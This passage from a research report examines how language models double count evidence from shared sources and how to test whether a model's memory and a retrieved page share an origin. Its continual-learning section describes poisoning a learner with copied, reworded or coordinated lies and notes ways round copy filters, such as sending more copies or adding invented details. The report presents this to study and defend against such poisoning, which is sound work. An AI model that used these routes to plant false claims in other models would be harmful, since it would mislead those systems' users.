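Krishna and colleagues tried instructing the models to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, the instruction cut GPT-5.5's errors from four in five calls to none, and the model still gave weight to the independent trial. The instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which still made the mistake in all five calls. The evidence is thin because only five of the study's 14 cases test shared trials in isolation, and repeated calls on one case are not new cases. The prompts also gave the trials' identifying numbers with the instruction, whereas web pages that share a source seldom indicate it.

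### Telling a model to count each source once

Instructing a model to count each source only once can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction in the artificial setting described earlier, in which two sources each lead to three reports and the exact probability is known. They gave 2,976 of these problems to four commercial models, first without and then with an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Each prompt included the reliability of a report (65%) and the correlation between errors in reports from the same source (one of four levels from 0 to 1).

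Suppose that all six reports say yes and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Each report that counts in full multiplies the odds by $0.65/0.35 = 1.86$. If the errors are independent, all six count:

$$1.86^6 \approx 41$$

which gives a probability of 0.98. The instruction leaves only two reports, so the odds are $1.86^2 \approx 3.4$ and the probability is 0.78. That is far too cautious. If each source's reports are copies, the exact answer is itself 0.78, and the instruction is right.

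A model that would have answered 0.98 to the first problem therefore does worse if it follows the instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both did worse in this way. Without the instruction, their answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 problems. When given the instruction, they followed the rule just as exactly, so their answers were wrong by as much as the rule was. The table gives the average squared difference from the exact probability when errors are independent, and the change caused by the instruction when the reports are copies.

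| Model | Error without the instruction, independent reports | Error with it, independent reports | Change in error, copied reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | −0.003 |

Without such an instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies from one source as roughly 2.9 separate reports, when they were worth one. The instruction almost eliminated this error for copies but made results worse when the reports were independent. It began to help at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

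GPT-6 Luna gained for a different reason. It often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability from the prompt. With the instruction it did so less often, and its answers moved closer to the exact ones even though it hardly ever followed the rule. With independent errors, 165 of its 744 answers matched the rule's output, but in 164 of those the rule's output was the same as the starting probability. (Its gain for copied reports was too small to distinguish from chance.)

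How well a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor measure of whether the instruction helps. Shao and colleagues recommend running each model with and without the instruction and comparing the errors. They also tried telling models, more gently, that copies and rewordings add nothing but separate reports from one source can still add something. This gentler wording never raised a commercial model's average error by more than 0.0002, but it usually helped little.

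The excellent results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol depended on prompts that stated the exact correlation, which web pages don't supply. With that information, both models came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all 998 problems. In a follow-up that described the correlation in everyday words instead, Opus came that close in 319 problems and Sol in 435. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because nobody could calculate the exact answer from the words alone.

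### Removing copies before a model reads them

Software can also remove copies before the model reads the reports, so the model doesn't have to discount them itself. Metales and colleagues tested this with a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new material after its release. In their simulation, reports arrived over 30 days. A judge model decided which claims to accept, and a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the accepted ones. Each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies.

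Simple counting failed. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, since most of those had fewer reports. Counting groups of matching reports instead of single reports did little better. The software that groups copies recognised 92% of lightly edited ones, but a copy it missed looked like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is

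$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$$

and a rule that required two groups accepted 57% of the copied lies. An attacker could improve on that by sending more copies.

The judges did better when the software showed them only the earliest report from each group. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 0.57 to 0.33, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.63 to 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least, from 0.75 to 0.65, because one report was usually enough for it to accept a lie. On average, none of the four judges' acceptance rates for true claims fell by more than 4.2 percentage points.

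Repetition did most of its harm by affecting whether the judge accepted a claim. When every claim was accepted, the learner absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people if it trained on every copy and 83% if it trained on only one copy of each claim. In both cases it repeatedly revisited accepted claims, so this doesn't show that a single exposure is enough for it to absorb a lie.

Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite the same 200 articles. Text-matching software linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals, because hardly any five-word sequences survived the rewriting.

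A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures, while a reporter who works separately tends to find new ones. Metales and colleagues used this difference to define the novelty of a later report $r$ compared with an earlier one $o$:

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of names, dates, figures and quotations in a report, and $N$, the novelty, is the share of those details in the later report that are missing from the earlier one. If a page has ten such details and only two are new, its novelty is 0.2. The software treated any report with a novelty below 0.4 as a copy. It caught 81–91% of the rewrites, depending on which model had written them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the software's detection rate fell to 74%.

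Metales and colleagues then inserted their claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both kinds of detection on them. The table gives the share of lies each judge accepted.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Rewrites | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
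| Two sources that agreed on the lie beforehand | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The result for reprints is too favourable, because the researchers had used the same text-matching software to find those reprints in the first place. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by about 10, since repetition had also led Llama 3.2 to accept true claims. Removing copies did not help against two sources that coordinated a lie without copying each other's text.

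The method also misses most ordinary borrowing. Among 63 pairs of real articles with the same source but different wording, it recognised only 17%, because journalists add names and figures when they rewrite an agency story. A travel blog that copied the date 1787 from the hotel's page into a long account of a weekend in Ellsmoor would probably pass as independent too, because most of the names in it would be new.

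### When a model already favours the answer it reads

All these methods compare reports in the prompt, but a model's memory has no text to compare. Kawada and Kellis came closer to the case of memory and search by measuring which answers a model already favoured before they showed it an answer.

The main test used arithmetic problems. For each problem, researchers found the wrong answer each model gave most often without help, then put that answer in the prompt as a calculator's output or a user's suggestion. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time, but accepted comparable wrong answers it had not given itself only 6% of the time. All nine models in this test accepted their own usual mistake more readily, although the difference was small in models that accepted almost any answer.

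Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with an equation for the odds of the answer shown, compared with the right answer:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = w \times \log(\text{odds before}) + \text{effect of the message}$$

A Bayesian reader would give its earlier beliefs full weight ($w = 1$) and add the message's effect to them. The nine models gave their own earlier leaning less weight, with $w$ between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight was lower when the answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user suggested it (0.30 to 0.85).

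Giving memory less weight could partly offset double counting. In the bathhouse calculation, using $w = 0.4$ for memory and full weight for the page would give $4^{1.4} \approx 7$, which lies between the correct values of 4 for a shared source and 16 for independent sources. However, the models in the experiment gave the message far too much weight. A single message typically multiplied the odds of the answer shown by at least a thousand. A model that reacted this way to a web page would be almost certain of 1787 after reading the hotel's page, whatever it remembered.

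A second message that presented the same answer differently had less effect than it would have had alone, and the models largely discounted identical repeats. Llama 3.2 and phi4 behaved differently as fact-checkers. They had no prior knowledge of the invented people, whereas a model can solve an arithmetic problem itself and may already be nearly certain after the first message.

Unlike in the Ellsmoor case, the models' usual mistakes in the arithmetic test came from the way they calculate, and the researchers did not trace them to any page. The experiment shows that an answer is more persuasive if the model already leans towards it, but not how much its persuasiveness changes if the model learned it from the same source that it is later shown.

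### Why conflict studies don't settle the question

Many other experiments involve both a model's memory and its prompt, but nearly all of them make the two disagree. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) looks for a way to steer a model towards one or the other by changing its internal activity. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counts the questions that a model answers correctly from memory but gets wrong after retrieval.

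Disagreement between a model's memory and a retrieved page is easier to study than agreement, because the answer shows which one the model followed. When both give 1787, the model answers 1787 whether it counts them as one source or two. The difference appears only in the model's confidence, or in how much contrary evidence it takes to change the answer.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models given contradictory passages favoured the one that matched their memory. A model that had learned 1787 from the hotel's page would therefore tend to favour that page over the town council's, even without a defence that compares both pages with its memory. The effect should be smaller for an obscure bathhouse than for a famous building, because in the paper's own tests models were more likely to stick to their memory when the subject was popular.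 Each step up on a logarithmic scale of popularity cut the odds of following the prompt by 31–40%.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have put one copy of a report in a model's weights and another in its prompt, then compared the result with two independent reports. Krishna and colleagues may have unintentionally put the same reports in both places. They used real trials, and some of the papers are years old, so GPT-5.5 was probably trained on them, but nobody measured what it had retained.

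Such an experiment could use invented towns, so that the researchers would control everything a model knew about them. The model would first train on one page about each town's bathhouse until it could state the opening year from memory. It would then answer questions with one of four things in the prompt:

- no page
- the page it had trained on
- a reworded copy of that page
- a page by a second invented writer who had looked up the date separately

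The model would also need to learn how often the invented writers make mistakes. If each writer's report multiplies the odds by 4, the evidence as a whole should multiply them by 4 in the first three conditions and by 16 in the last. Rereading a page can help a model that remembers it badly, so the researchers would have to use only dates that the model recalls reliably. To measure the model's confidence, they could record the probability it assigns to the year, then add contrary reports until its answer changes.

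The comparison between the reworded copy and the second writer's page matters most. A model might recognise the exact page from training because its wording is familiar, just as GPT-5.5 recognised literal repeats. A reworded copy is much harder to recognise, since training leaves no record of which page a date came from. If the reworded copy and the second writer's page both state only that the bathhouse opened in 1787, the model will probably treat them the same way. It would then be wrong about at least one of them, either by counting the copy as a second source or by giving the real second source too little weight.

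A further condition could add a note that the model had trained on the same page. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the one-source note suggests that this would make some models more cautious, perhaps too cautious, while phi4's response suggests that it would have no effect on others.

This experiment can be built from existing work. Researchers have trained small models on invented facts with a controlled number of repetitions, and Shao and colleagues' method gives exact answers for dependent reports. In Metales and colleagues' simulation of continual learning, one model judged the reports and another learned from them. The learner would only need to judge the reports as well, so that it reads the second copy of a lie after it has already learned the first.

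## Checking whether memory and a retrieved page share a source

Researchers can choose the page a model trains on in an experiment, but with a finished model they have to infer what it trained on from the page a search tool returned and from what the model can state without that page. Five tests can produce evidence that the model learned the page or its claim, but none can prove on its own that the model's memory and the page are independent.

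### The date test: when training ended

The date test compares the day a page first went online with the day the model's training ended. If the page came later, the model can't have learned from it. But both dates are often wrong or missing.

Anthropic gives two cutoff dates for each of its models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. The test should use the later date, because someone who used the January date would wrongly rule out a page from March 2025 as a possible training source. In Anthropic's *Models overview* from April 2026, the two dates are the same for one model and five months apart for two others.

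A cutoff may also cover only pretraining. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the pretraining data of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to September 2025 and its later training data to May 2026. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot stated no cutoff in the documents the review examined. Published lists don't always agree. For GPT-5.4, *ORQA* (2026) uses June 2025 and *Re-Search* (2026) uses August 2025, so a page from July 2025 would fall after the cutoff on the first list but not on the second.

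Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy as the events became more recent. Grok-4 gave November 2023 as its cutoff but did well on questions about news up to late 2024. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff is in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because Anthropic added newer text in a later stage of training.

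In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) call the date that best matches a model's knowledge its effective cutoff, and show that this date can differ between sources. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and looked for the month whose text each model predicted best. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. New Common Crawl snapshots still contained old versions, and deduplication missed copies that differed in small details such as citation numbers.

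If the hotel had corrected 1787 to 1887 on its page a year before the model's cutoff, the model might still have learned mainly from older copies with 1787.

An effective cutoff is the wrong date for the date test, however, because it marks where a model's knowledge becomes sparse, and the training data may continue well past that point. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured effective cutoffs for 15 models by asking them to recall market movements month by month, and found that some were up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. A page from those eight months could be one of the few recent pages the model learned.

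The stated date can also be too early. DeepSeek's public summary mentions training data collected up to about May 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Jia's audit dates the model's knowledge to as late as July, according to *Re-Search*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore recommends using the model's release date as a firm limit, since most developers don't change a version's weights after release. This lengthens the period for which it is unclear whether the model trained on a page. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, has a stated cutoff of January 2025 and came out in May, so pages from the months between may or may not have been in its training data.

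### The date test: when the page appeared

Many pages have no usable date. *ORQA* tried to date the web sources behind 480 questions about professional knowledge from their addresses or hosts, and failed for 54.4% of them.

Search engines' date filters don't solve this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used the filters on Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before a chosen day. Of the pages returned, 33.2% from Google and 34.5% from DuckDuckGo contained information from after that day. A language model judged the pages, and its scores matched those of human reviewers in 76% of a sample.

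Pages with early dates contained later information for several reasons. Some owners had kept adding to old pages, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. A news article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

In all these cases, the text was newer than the page's date. This makes the date test too cautious, because it can't rule out that the model learned a sentence that was actually written after its training. The opposite error, a date newer than the text, is more dangerous. If the hotel's owner redesigns the website in 2026 and the software puts the new date on every page, the history page will look too new for the model to have learned from it, and its agreement with the model's memory will look like independent confirmation.

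Even a correct date on a page doesn't show how old the page's information is. A travel site's new article may repeat the year 1787 from a ten-year-old blog that the model trained on.

### The archive test

The archive test is a search for the page's address in Common Crawl's index, across every snapshot. A capture proves the page was online by the capture date, whatever date the page now displays. The saved text also shows whether the page contained the claim at that time.

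A capture doesn't prove that any model trained on the page, because developers' filters may have removed it. The claim may also be missing from the saved copy because the page loads its text with JavaScript or because Common Crawl cuts off very long files. Common Crawl says it raised the size limit from 1 MiB to 5 MiB in March 2025.

A page's absence from Common Crawl is even harder to interpret, especially from the latest snapshot alone, because the crawler seldom revisits pages that don't change. Common Crawl is testing a new version of its host index that counts the pages it has already fetched from a site and doesn't yet need to fetch again. That count can show that the crawler has covered a site well even if the latest snapshot has few of its pages. But even if an address is missing from every snapshot, an AI company's own crawler may have collected the page, and other archived pages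 may contain the claim.

Searching the archived text can find some of those other pages. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* offers a free search of about 18.5 billion documents from seven monthly crawls, January to July 2025. It matches exact characters, including capitals, so a search for "opened in 1787" would miss "Founded in 1787". A search for "Ellsmoor" alone would return every page in those crawls that names the town, and a person could then check each page for the opening year.

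### The corpus test

The corpus test searches the text a model was trained on, after all filtering. It works only for models whose developers publish that text. The main examples are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that takes a model's answer and finds phrases in it that also occur word for word in the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, this means searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the researchers sorted every position in the data alphabetically beforehand, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. The tool first finds the longest matching phrases, then ranks them by how unlikely their words are:

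$$P(\text{phrase}) = \prod_i p(t_i)$$

Here $p(t_i)$ is how common the token $t_i$ is in the training data. Long phrases with rare words have the lowest values, and the tool keeps about one phrase for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then shows up to ten documents for each phrase, most relevant first.

A match can be accidental. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the model wrongly said that he worked at Anthropic. The tool matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to pages about other people. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily the cause of an answer or evidence for it.

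For a single claim, searching the data directly with infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace, works better. It can find documents in which "Ellsmoor" and "1787" occur within 100 tokens of each other, regardless of the words between them. But if a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks only a random selection of them by default, so it can return no results for a pair of words that does occur near each other. The number 1787 is probably that common, so searching for the town's name alone is safer.

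The table gives the coverage of these tools in mid-2026, based partly on infini-gram's *API Endpoint*.

| Tool | What it searches | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | Training data of Ai2's open models, including Olmo 3 | Exact phrases from the model's answer |
| infini-gram | Training data of OLMo 2 and OLMoE, plus DCLM, Dolma 1.7, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 | Exact phrases, alone or near each other |
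| infini-gram mini | Seven Common Crawl crawls from 2025, plus DCLM and the Pile | Exact characters |

The tools have uses beyond this test. Ai2 (2026) reports that a group at Stony Brook University uses infini-gram to trace phrases in books flagged as AI-written. Ai2 also points out that open data lets researchers see which version of a document a model trained on. They could therefore check whether a model trained on the hotel's page from before or after a correction.

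If a complete search of the training data finds no mention of Ellsmoor, the model can't have learned the date from a page that names the town. Its answer of 1787 is then probably a guess, and it would be just as likely to guess 1787 if that date were wrong. If so, its agreement with the retrieved page adds no evidence for the date.

Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, came closest to running the corpus test on a search system. Stolfo gave Pythia 12B three Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, then checked every sentence of the model's answers against those paragraphs and against the five training documents closest in meaning. Searching by meaning can catch paraphrases that an exact search misses. About 44% of the sentences had support in the paragraphs, the training documents or both. More than half of those supported sentences, roughly a quarter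 of all sentences, had support in both.

Much of that double support is probably the same Wikipedia text counted twice, because the model's training data, the Pile, includes a copy of Wikipedia. Stolfo also suggests that some of it is common knowledge that appears in many places. The method can't distinguish these cases because it checks whether documents support a sentence, not whether one document copied another. The automatic checker also makes mistakes; human reviewers agreed with it in 82% of cases.

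Only the developer of a closed model can run this test on it. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "a proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets and other sources, without listing any pages. The obstacle is access to the data, since Liu and colleagues' method works for any operator that holds the full training data. A developer could search its own collection and tell outsiders whether it contains a particular page, without releasing the rest.

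### The completion test

The completion test is the one that DFRLab used on Llama, giving the model the opening of a page to see whether it continued with the original text. A long exact match is strong evidence because luck can't explain it. If a model that had never seen the text could guess each next word correctly half the time, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be

$$0.5^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}$$

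A short match is much weaker evidence than a long one, and standard text such as a legal notice may match because thousands of pages contain it. Repeating the test helps. DFRLab, for example, changed the model's settings and still got the correct title of a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary. Even if the match holds up, the model may have learned the text from a copy at another web address.

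A failure doesn't rule out training, since the model may have learned the date without memorising the wording. So it is worth testing the claim too, by turning search off and asking when the bathhouse opened. If the model answers 1787 in most of 20 attempts, it remembers the date, although the test can't show where the date came from. Asking the same question about invented bathhouses shows how often the model answers 1787 just because it is a plausible date for a spa town.

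Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than looking for an exact match, but it works better for groups of pages than for a single page. When Cheng and colleagues reduced their sample from 5,000 Wikipedia articles to 50, the effective cutoffs became less consistent.

### The marker test

The other tests examine existing pages, but in a marker test the researcher publishes new ones. These pages are harmless and contain invented facts that appear nowhere else, such as the catalogue number of an imaginary vase. The researcher then looks for the pages in new snapshots and search results, and asks later models for the facts with search turned off.

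Ron Stoner's invented card-game championship came close to this, but Stoner tested only live search. In a fuller test, the researcher would publish many invented facts, some on one site and others on ten. Some pages would allow both training and search crawlers, and others would block one kind. The researcher would also keep some facts unpublished to measure how often a model guesses right.

Guessing is easy to rule out when each marker contains a number. Suppose there are 200 markers and a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each number. On average it would guess 0.2 of them correctly, and the chance of guessing three or more is about 0.1%. A model that gives three correct numbers has almost certainly learned some of them.

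If the model gives none of the markers, its developer may still have trained it on every page, because one mention of a fact is often too little for a model to learn it. The researcher also has to wait for a new model, which can take a year or more. Markers can only show how often pages like the hotel's reach a model, not whether the hotel's own page did, and only if the marker sites have similar links, age and language.

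### Lineage records

All five tests are attempts to reconstruct a claim's unrecorded history. A lineage record stores that history with the claim. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows the idea from hadith scholarship, in which Muslim scholars judged sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad by the complete chain of people who had passed them on. In Raja's system, a chain might consist of a website, the program that extracted its text and the model that summarised it. Each link has a reliability grade, and the chain takes the grade of its least reliable link. A second chain can raise the claim's grade only if it is independent of the first.

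Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. The system set aside every claim whose chain included a rejected source. But when it had to infer the sources' grades from past errors, it got only three of four right. The source it missed had the highest error rate but appeared too rarely in the data to be graded. A small hotel's website would also appear too rarely.

A search system could keep such records for the pages it retrieves, but not for the model's memory, because training doesn't store a chain for each fact. Raja's rules downgrade any claim with a gap in its chain. The 1787 that the model remembers has no chain, so under those rules it could not count as independent support for the hotel's page.

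### The bathhouse date in all five tests

Suppose a closed model with a stated cutoff of July 2025 is released in October 2025. A year later, its search tool returns the hotel's page, which displays the date March 2026. The results in the table are invented.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The page's date is five months after the model's release | The model did not learn from this page |
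| Archive | The April 2025 snapshot has the page, with 1787 in its text; a travel blog in the same crawl also has 1787 | The page is older than its date, and the claim had already spread |
| Corpus | The model's data is closed; OLMo 2's data has no mention of Ellsmoor | Nothing about this model |
| Completion | The model can't continue the page, but gives 1787 in 18 of 20 attempts without search | The model remembers the date but not the wording |
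| Marker | On similar sites, the model learned no facts published once, but 4 of 20 published on ten sites | The date may have reached the model through copies |

The system should decide which results can overrule others, rather than count the results on each side. A count would favor the date test and the failed completion over the archive, two to one. But the April capture overrules the page's own date, because Common Crawl recorded the page on a known day. The failed completion doesn't overrule the 18 answers of 1787. The system should ignore the OLMo 2 result, because OLMo 2's training data is older than the April snapshot and belongs to another model.

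The model gives 1787 from memory, and archived copies of the hotel's page and a blog both gave that year before the model's cutoff. The tests don't prove that the model learned it from either, but a shared source is now much more likely than not. The exact probability makes little difference to the result. With the earlier values of 0.8 and 0.2 for a report's accuracy, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 if the chance of a shared source is 75%, and 4.26 if it is 90%. One report alone has a ratio of 4. The system should therefore treat memory and page as roughly one report and look for another source, such as the council's page.

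If the archive instead has no trace of the hotel's page and a text search finds no older page with 1787, the system could provisionally accept the March 2026 date and give the agreement more weight. The agreement still shouldn't get full weight, because a page that Common Crawl missed could be the source of both the model's memory and the hotel's text.

A historian's article would make a better second source. Suppose the article was published after the model's release, gives the year as 1887 and includes a photograph of the council's minutes. If the model also answers 1887 with search turned off, it can't have learned the year from the article, and the photograph shows that the historian took it from the minutes, not the web. The system could then count the article and the model's memory as two reports of what the minutes contain, although both would be wrong if the council's clerk had written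 down the wrong year.
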